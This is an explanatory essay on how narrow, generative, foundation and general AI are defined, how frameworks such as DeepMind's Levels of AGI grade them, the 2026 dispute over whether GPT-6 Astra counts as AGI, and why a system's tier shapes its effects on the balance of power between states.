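# Narrow, generative, foundation and general AI: why their geopolitical effects differ

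## What do narrow, generative, foundation and general AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Writers on technology and international politics often sort AI into four classes. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of related tasks. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code. A foundation model learns from broad data, and users can adapt it to many tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ. Many writers rank the four as tiers, from least to most capable, and "tier" is a convenient word for them whether or not they form a single ranking.

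The four terms arose separately and classify systems by different criteria. "Narrow AI" describes the scope of a system's task, "generative AI" the kind of output it produces, "foundation model" the way it is built, and "AGI" how it compares with people. In everyday use, people blur these distinctions. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced systems and notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

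### How developers make and run a model

Early AI programs mostly followed rules that programmers had written, but most current systems learn from examples. They do this with a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights (or parameters). Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. The training program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

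Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and cannot take the weights back afterwards.

Running a model, also called inference, means calculating an output from new input while the weights stay fixed. Training and inference both need compute, or computing power, which requires specialised chips and the electricity to drive them. A single run takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training takes, but a popular service performs runs all day. Engineers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* includes several definitions of frontier models, the most capable foundation models at a given date. Some use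 a threshold of training compute, with 10^26 operations as one proposed threshold, while others compare a model's abilities with those of the best existing models.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, rather than one that answers a question and stops. The model receives a goal and chooses an action, such as searching a database or running code. The software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. This loop lets a model that only produces text operate other software and work on a job for hours.

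### Narrow AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) described narrow AI as systems for "deliberately constrained tasks". The standard example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations using two neural networks, one that proposed promising moves and another that estimated which side was winning. Its weights encoded only Go on a 19-by-19 board, so it could not play chess or forecast the weather. Horowitz saw no prospect of such a program doing anything beyond its task.

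The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) believed that the term "narrow AI" came from a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel's examples were IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov, and the self-driving car from Stanford University that won a desert race run by the Pentagon's research agency. He thought that each did one thing very intelligently but had no understanding of context.

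"Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them or by what method. Deep Blue ran on rules and AlphaGo on learned weights, but both count as narrow. The science writer George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

A narrow task can still be important to a government. Horowitz observed that software for tagging holiday photographs does the same basic task as software for Project Maven, a US military programme to automate the analysis of drone video. Both quickly find and label objects in images. But *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* argued that the famous successes came in carefully controlled settings such as games, and that the same algorithms are brittle, meaning they can fail badly when conditions differ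 from those their makers planned for. Conditions at a port, at a border or on a battlefield are not carefully controlled, and an adversary has reason to make them less predictable.

### Generative AI

Generative AI is defined by its output. A generative model can produce an image, whereas a classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "ship" or "no ship".

The word "generative" comes from statistics, though no single person coined its present sense. Statisticians distinguish a discriminative model, which estimates the probability of a label given the data, *p*(label | image), from a generative model, which estimates how the data themselves are distributed, *p*(image). With a good enough estimate of *p*(image), a computer can sample new images that resemble those in the training data. The phrase "generative AI" passed into general use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT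 in late 2022, and by then it covered almost any system that makes content on request, whatever its underlying mathematics.

A language model generates text one piece at a time, using all the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, *p*(x₁)·*p*(x₂ | x₁)·*p*(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Many image generators are instead trained to remove random noise that the developer has added to real pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and uses the model to remove it step by step, guided by a written description.

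In both cases the basic training rewards output that resembles the data. Much of what people write is accurate, so output that resembles it is often true, but a fluent false sentence can also score well. Developers add further training to reduce this problem. The definition of generative AI also doesn't specify breadth, so a program that can only draw imaginary faces is both generative and narrow.

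### Foundation models

More than a hundred researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 in a long survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They defined it as any model that is "trained on broad data", generally by self-supervision at scale, and that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work with language, and CLIP, which links images to text.

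Building and using a foundation model takes two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large and varied collection of data and sets the model a practice task whose answers are already in the data. BERT's task was to guess a missing word from the words around it. Given "I like ___ sprouts", for example, the model should assign a high probability to "Brussels". The GPT models' task was to guess the next word. This approach, called self-supervision, is much cheaper than older methods, which needed people to label each training example by hand and so put a practical limit on the amount of data. To predict words well across millions of documents, a model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how the world works.

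The second stage is adaptation, which has two common forms. In fine-tuning, someone with some data and skill continues training the model on a smaller set of examples from the job, such as legal contracts or X-ray images, which changes the weights. In prompting, the user leaves the weights unchanged and describes the task in ordinary words. The description can be a single sentence or include a few worked examples.

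Neural networks and transfer learning, which means applying what a model has learned from one task to another, were already decades old in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the change to scale, which they traced to better chips, far more training data, and the Transformer, a model design that spreads its calculations efficiently across many processors.

The Stanford group summed up the significance of foundation models in two words, *emergence* and *homogenization*. Emergence means that an ability arises from training without anyone building it in. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could be adapted by prompt alone, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. Homogenization means that many applications come to use the same methods, and eventually the same models. In the group's account, machine learning in the 1990s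 let many applications share one learning algorithm, deep learning after 2010 let them share one network design, and foundation models let them share one trained model. By 2021, nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models.

An improvement to a shared model benefits everything that depends on it, and a flaw spreads the same way. The risk is greater when the model's abilities emerged instead of being designed, because its developers may not know where the flaws are. For relations between states, this is probably the most consequential part of the 2021 account, since it implies that many countries' ministries, banks and armies could come to depend on a few models from a few suppliers, and so share the same defects.

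The Stanford researchers chose the name "foundation model" because such a model is incomplete by itself, and whatever is built on it depends on its being sound, which they said nobody could yet vouch for. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, because the approach extends to images, proteins and much else, and "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the model is unfinished.

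### Artificial general intelligence

The oldest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which he wrote at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods atom by atom. Most of the paper concerns the arsenals this technology could produce and whether rivals who had them could keep the peace. AI appears in the paper as a second route to the same dangers.

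Under Gubrud's definition, the systems must rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He cared about whether they could replace people in jobs ranging from organising a mine or a factory to piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious or to imitate the brain.

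The reasoning behind that test is economic as much as military. Gubrud held that people, more than materials or machinery, limit what a country can produce and how large a war it can fight. People tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. They also take about twenty years to educate, whereas a computer and its program can be copied as fast as a factory can make the hardware. A system that met the definition would remove that limit. This definition is narrower and more practical than "a machine that thinks", and it makes AGI a matter of state power from the outset.

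Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it spread only after it was coined a second time, around 2002. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalled editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI and struggling to find a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-founded DeepMind, whose AlphaGo became the textbook example of narrow AI. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out to him.

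Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly the same thing as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel avoided the phrase because its opposite, "weak AI", sounds dismissive of programs that can beat anyone at chess, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's question of whether a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that intelligence tests aim to measure. Goertzel admitted that no real system would ever be general without limit. In the 2007 piece, he placed AGI between narrow programs and a mathematical ideal of total generality that would need more computing power than the universe contains. He imagined a system that could adapt as a person does in a new country, learning the language and customs well enough to get by.

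The two origins of the term emphasize somewhat different abilities. Gubrud asked whether a machine could take over human work, and Goertzel asked whether it could adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. A system might take over a wide range of jobs, after heavy training on each, and still adapt poorly to new situations.

Many definitions of AGI followed. *AGI*, a short overview by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and purely financial yardsticks, such as $100 billion in profits. METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects lasting months. Other researchers have proposed graded scales instead of a single threshold. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across nearly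 all cognitive work, is a separate concept, though Musser reports that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said flatly that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser seems right that some older definitions were met years ago, while others require abilities that current systems lack.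 Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends on the speaker's definition, which is seldom given.

Legislators have the same difficulty. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress used Section 1535 of the annual defence act, the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), to order the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to study rivals' pursuit of it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

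### Deterrence and strategic stability

Gubrud used the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate, which works only if enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. It usually relies on submarines armed with nuclear missiles, because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy.

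Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for arms. Gubrud, following Cold War theory, distinguished arms race stability from crisis stability. An arms race is unstable when surging ahead would bring an advantage, and stable when rivals would match each increase. A crisis is unstable when whoever moves first, by mobilising, seizing ground or attacking, would do markedly better in the fighting. Both kinds of stability depend on what each government believes about the other's forces, and much of that belief comes from observing them.

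### One port, four systems

Suppose a government uses satellites to watch a foreign port where missile submarines are based. The number at the pier gives it some idea of how many are at sea and out of reach.

A narrow detector can count ships in satellite images. Analysts draw boxes around the ships in several thousand old images, and engineers train a model to do the same on new ones. The model then processes every image that arrives, faster than any team of analysts could. It detects only what the analysts labelled, so it would miss a row of fuel lorries on the quay, which might mean that the ships are about to leave. It may well label a plywood decoy of the right shape as a submarine.

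A generative model can turn the detector's counts and last week's reports into a morning summary, which might say that four submarines are at the pier, one fewer than on Tuesday. The draft takes seconds and reads well, but it may also include a reason for the departure that no image supports, in the same confident tone as the count. An analyst therefore has to check each sentence against the evidence.

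With a foundation model, the agency no longer builds a separate tool for every question. It takes one model pretrained on images and text and fine-tunes it on a few hundred labelled pictures of this port. The next month it adapts the same model to airfields, then to railway yards. For a new question, such as whether there are lorries on the quay, an analyst may only need to type it. Each additional job takes little extra work, but homogenization means that the jobs also share the model's errors. If the underlying model misreads ships under snow, it misreads aircraft and trains under snow too, at every site on the list and perhaps in allied agencies that adapted the same model.

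An AGI, in Gubrud's sense, could do the whole assignment without analysts, and the official who requested the assessment would be the first person to read it. If the official asked whether the fleet was preparing for war, the system would work out what evidence could settle the question, request satellite passes and intercepted signals, consider whether the lorries were put there to be seen, write the assessment, and revise it when new pictures came in. An agent running on a foundation model could do some of these steps in sequence, with analysts setting the questions and catching the errors.

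## Are the four tiers steps on one ladder?

The four names describe different properties, so they don't form one ladder. "Narrow" refers to a system's scope, "generative" to its output, "foundation" to how it is built, and "general" to its performance. One system can therefore fit several of the names at once, and a system from a supposedly higher tier can be worse at a job than one from a lower tier.

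OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 is both generative and narrow, because it turns written descriptions into pictures and does little else. A foundation model, in turn, need not be generative. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained SciBERT on scientific papers, following the design of BERT, one of the Stanford group's own examples of a foundation model. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used SciBERT to identify which of 35 million articles and preprints were about AI. In that job the model takes in text and outputs a label, without writing any text. SciBERT is therefore a counterexample to the first premise of a possible defense of the ladder, which is that the upper rungs still contain the lower ones because every foundation model generates something and every AGI will be a foundation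 model.

AGI also need not start as a foundation model. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a machine with the required abilities would qualify even if engineers built it in an entirely different way.

Developers don't move through the tiers in order either. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) describes movement in both directions. Alibaba, which makes broad language models, has also released separate models for code, mathematics, speech recognition and images, and Google DeepMind has a model that only forecasts weather. Meanwhile, companies use generative tools for work that once needed a specialised system, such as fraud detection. Kerry and Mishra use two classes, narrow AI and "general-purpose or generative AI". This division works for chatbots, which are both general-purpose and generative, but it leaves no obvious place for DALL-E 2, which only generates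 images.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposes the best-known alternative to the ladder, a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

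| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
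| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's percentile threshold on most cognitive tasks. A chatbot that writes short essays at the 60th percentile but is unreliable at mathematics and facts therefore stays at level 1, which is where Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023.

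They fixed θ but left *T* and the meaning of "most" open. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably below 100 percent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They offered no benchmark. The grid therefore gives a way to organise claims about a system, but anyone who wants to settle one still has to choose the tasks.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It is superhuman because it does this better than the world's leading scientists, and narrow because it does nothing else.

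Morris and colleagues put DALL-E 2 in the narrow column as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. This is looser than their stated threshold, which compares a system with people who *can* draw. They did not rate it Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that in practice it might be only Competent, because most users could not write prompts that got the best out of it.

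GPT-6 Astra belongs in the general column, but its row is harder to determine. The results collected by the AGI Society include 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. None of these scores shows where Astra ranks among skilled adults. The closest human comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and requires it to work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. This result is important because the general column requires an ability to learn new skills. Competent AGI, the first empty cell in 2023, looks like a reasonable minimum for Astra, which performs well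 above that level on many individual tasks.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the software around the model. With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next.

### How general is general?

A two-valued generality axis puts a Go program and a self-driving car in the same column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know the degree. They proposed five levels above zero:

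- G.1: one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is here.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving. Waymo's driverless car is here.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. They placed ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

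Generality is one of four dimensions in their scheme. The others are autonomy (how much a system does without direction), goal complexity, and efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. An agent that only acts inside a simulation scores lower on efficacy than one with the same degree of control over physical objects. Waymo's car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy. This matters a good deal for international politics because a narrow system that steers a vehicle or a weapon may have larger and less reversible effects than a broad one that answers questions.

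The scale's weakness is its coarse middle. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share G.3, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude, with its tools, above ChatGPT on everything else. The step from G.3 to G.4 also depends on what counts as a domain and as success in it, and they specified no test for either.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rating with a profile across ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Generation, which is a whole tier in the four-way sorting, is one of the ten faculties in this profile.

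In this method, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, all checked by an outside party and never seen by the system's developers. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Then they calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. A system might score at the 99th percentile in reasoning and the 30th in learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to struggle with at least some real work, which an average of the two scores would hide.

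This comparison group is less demanding than the one in *Levels of AGI*. Beating the median adult at a legal question is much easier than beating the median lawyer, so a system could score well on the profile and still rate only as Emerging on the grid for that task.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with invented systems and reported no results for real ones. Many of the abilities on their list did not yet have good tests, and the gaps were large for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also recommended testing a whole system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and users never interact with the model alone. On that view, both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are legitimate because they measure two different systems.

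Other scales use different criteria for what counts as a higher level. By 2024, OpenAI had a five-tier scale that included AI doing the "work of an organization" (Fortune, 2024), which has no counterpart among DeepMind's levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ties its labels to numerical conditions. Its "Self-Improving AI" level, for example, requires a system to show improvement in at least one domain for seven days in a row. Exact numbers make a claim easier to check, but they aren't a reason to set the boundary at seven days.

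### Has AGI arrived?

Much of the dispute that followed Astra's release is easier to understand on the grid, because the participants use "AGI" for different cells. Morris and colleagues had already placed older definitions on the grid. They thought most of them, including Legg's, matched Competent AGI, but that the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, was closer to Exceptional AGI.

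Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets the lowest threshold for AGI. He told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. He argues that predicting the next word differs from other narrow tasks because it requires knowledge that lets users ask the model for an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day already qualified as AGI. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable.

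Brockman said of AGI after the launch of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As evidence he pointed to Astra's use of a computer to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. That falls far short of showing that the model meets the definition of AGI in his own company's charter. The question matters less to OpenAI than it once did, because AGI is no longer a contractual trigger in its agreement with Microsoft, according to a remark by Brockman that Siegler relays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

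Google DeepMind's official view is that AGI is close, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The company's chairman, Demis Hassabis, uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He had long said five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 he said three to five, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026).

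Hassabis also expects a general system to be original. His "Einstein Test" is whether a system given all scientific knowledge from before 1901 could produce, unprompted, the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December, he said that current models still make mistakes on basic problems and could not come up with a conjecture as original as the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026). Inconsistency is a fair objection to calling a system general, but the Einstein Test is a strange criterion for *human-level* intelligence because almost no human would pass it.

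Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. By his definition, one such failure would show that Astra is not AGI, whereas *Levels of AGI* allows some failures. He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is one part of intelligence. ARC Prize partly agrees, in that it called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

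Other critics object to how the machines get their results. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, and would learn better than people from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, after using Astra, said it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark. Morris and colleagues deliberately left how a system gets its results out of their definition, so Bach could accept all of Astra's scores and still not call it AGI.

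*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held if AGI means task performance, but failed on the DeepMind levels, on a battery modelled on human intelligence tests, and on efficiency at learning new skills. It could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on an earlier ARC-AGI test scored 24 percent. Astra's results have since weakened the case against AGI's arrival on skill learning, and probably on the DeepMind levels too. There is a good case that AGI is here by the Competent AGI standard, but it is not here by Hassabis's or Walsh's.

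### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would rather stop using AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the shared word gives a false impression of a shared aim. They also argue that using it this way weakens the science, because experiments can't refute claims about something undefined, and makes choices about values look technical. Defining AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work, for example, assumes that paid work is what counts. In September 2026, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the same complaint about OpenAI's charter, pointing out that it leaves out care and ethical judgement.

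Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find "generality" no clearer than "intelligence", and list eight meanings of it in machine learning. A system may be called general because it performs many tasks, because people can train it for any task, or because it copes with data unlike its training data, and it can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Researchers who promise a general tool can also put off deciding what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of general AI with many specific goals, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

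The reply is that governments and contracts need thresholds. Aguilera Briones points out that a rule that applies "when AGI arrives" is useless until someone defines AGI, and that whoever defines it gains power over when the rule takes effect. He is particularly concerned about countries that import their definitions. If a government writes a laboratory's definition into law, the laboratory has in effect helped decide when that law applies. He thinks such countries need institutions that can contest, certify and revise the criterion for AGI, an ability he calls "definitional sovereignty". Burnell and colleagues likewise say that the lack of a clear measure makes it hard for policymakers to govern well.

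These arguments show that thresholds are needed, but the threshold need not be AGI. A rule can take effect when a model has a particular ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, whatever the model is called. Morris and colleagues cite one such policy, the 2023 safety levels of the AI developer Anthropic, which link precautions to specific dangerous capabilities. But legislators have already started using the term "AGI", as the U.S. Congress did in the defence act of December 2025. Officials will need a definition to apply laws that use it, even if researchers abandon the term.

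### Definitions and national rankings

The choice of definition also affects which country seems to be ahead. To see how much, Murdick, Dunham and Melot, the researchers who used SciBERT, took the most-cited one percent of AI articles for each year from 2010 to 2019 and calculated the shares from China, the United States and the European Union. They used these shares as a rough measure of leadership.

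In AI as a whole, China overtook the EU in 2015 and the United States in 2018. It passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but it had not done so in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. That field produced BERT and the GPT models, so an official who looked only at the overall figure would have missed an American lead in the research behind foundation models.

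The method of deciding what counts as an AI article made even more difference. Murdick and colleagues compared SciBERT with a keyword search and a system from the publisher Elsevier, and all three agreed on only 19 percent of the articles that any of them selected. The Allen Institute for AI, using a different definition and different ways of counting, had projected that China would overtake the United States in 2025, seven years later than the SciBERT result. Changing the database alone moved the crossover dates by one to three years. Citation shares from 2019 don't show who leads now, and they measured research, not factories or armies. But the seven-year gap came from analysts' choices, and a government could easily have mistaken it for a fact about China.

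Max (2025), writing on international relations in *High vs. Low AGI*, proposes sorting AGI by who builds it and for what purpose. "Low-AGI" means commercial systems sold to the public, under outside regulation and on a schedule set by quarterly earnings. "High-AGI" means systems that states develop in secret for defence and intelligence, putting reliability and control ahead of breadth. Max expects governments to cooperate on technical standards for commercial systems while competing over the secret ones, much as the EU and Russia kept trading energy while their security relations collapsed.

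The distinction is useful for thinking about secrecy and accountability, but it adds a fifth criterion to the existing four and doesn't indicate what a system can do. Max counts consumer foundation models as low-AGI, so a system can get the label without meeting any particular standard of generality. Max also says the boundary is porous, since state programmes can acquire commercial advances by hiring people, reverse-engineering products or spying.

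## Why would a system's tier change its effect on power between states?

Five properties that tend to vary with a system's tier explain its effect on relations between states better than the tier's name alone. They are what the system costs to build, how easily others can copy it, how many sectors of an economy can use it, how much organisations have to change before they benefit, and whether it speeds up research on better AI, which is known as an AI feedback loop.

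### What each property does

Cost limits how many states can build a system. Most governments could afford to build a narrow system such as a ship detector. A frontier model needs so much computing power, energy and capital that few countries can build one, though many more can afford to run one. Nobody knows what AGI would cost. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers both extremes. If the cost is very high, only the United States and perhaps China could reach the important thresholds. If it is very low, small groups might develop weapons that only states can develop now.

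How easily rivals can copy a system affects how long a state's lead lasts. A rival that can't steal or download a model's weights may still use distillation, training a cheaper model to imitate the better one's answers. This requires being able to query the model, so a chatbot with millions of customers is more exposed than a narrow system inside a warship, such as a sonar classifier. The classifier may also depend on decades of classified recordings, so even a rival that knew how it worked would have to collect its own.

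The number of sectors a system serves limits its economic effect. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) distinguish the variety of a technology's uses from the range of industries that use it. Screws have a wide range but no variety, because almost every industry uses them, but only to fasten things together. Computers and electricity have both. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that keeps improving, spreads almost everywhere, and has benefits that depend on changes in the technologies around it.

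Foundation models probably differ most from earlier narrow systems in how much a country has to build before it can use them. Writers were already calling AI a general-purpose technology when nearly every working system was narrow. The method was general, but every ministry or factory that wanted to use it needed people who could build a new system for the job. A foundation model is a general-purpose product, so a country can skip much of the building, though it still has to find uses for the model.

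The need for organisational change is the property most likely to delay a system's benefits. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* contrasts two American projects. Project Maven, which analyses drone video, was easy to accept because it speeds up an existing job and doesn't threaten anyone of high status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have displaced pilots, and the Navy instead funded a refuelling drone that supports piloted aircraft. Both projects used narrow AI, so a system's tier doesn't determine how much an organisation has to change. It is unclear how much change AGI would require. Using it fully might mean redesigning whole ministries, but a system that can do a person's job might also fit into an organisation designed for people.

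A temporary lead in AI can grow if the leader's systems help build better ones. AlphaGo's skill at Go did not help DeepMind's engineers build its successor. Foundation models that write code already do some of the work of AI research, and an AGI could by definition do most or all of the research done on a computer. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that if frontier development stays as expensive as it is now and advanced models can rapidly improve themselves, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up.

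### Does commercial AI level the field?

Horowitz described AI as an enabler, closer to the internal combustion engine or electricity than to a missile. He bases his prediction for the balance of power on what he calls adoption capacity theory. According to this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires, and that speed determines how much the first adopter gains. The money required depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether companies have commercial reasons to develop the technology. The organisational change required is greatest when an innovation alters what a military thinks its main task is, or which of its officers have the most prestige.

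His main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used the aircraft mainly to spot for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed. Similarly, every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct an army quickly.

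Horowitz then set out two futures for narrow AI. In one, the algorithms that armies need are close to those that companies sell, so they spread fast and no country leads for long. The gap narrows between the United States and China, and among other countries. He compared this to the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel and chemicals, which had many competitors, rather than the two-country space race. In the other, the most valuable military systems, which might include software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, have no civilian equivalent. Rivals would have to steal or reinvent them, so the United States, China and Russia would pull away from everyone else, though they might also overtake one another.

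Foundation models are commercial, which by Horowitz's theory should make them spread, but they are also extremely expensive to train, which should concentrate them. He allowed for this in 2018, when he noted that computing costs could price out all but the wealthiest companies and countries. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The use of foundation models will probably spread widely, while the ability to build them stays with a few companies and countries.

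Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They agree with Horowitz that AI is general-purpose, but reject the idea that commercial technology tends to level the military balance. To electrify, for example, an army needs engineers, suppliers and repair shops as well as generators, and only a civilian economy can support these across hundreds of different applications.

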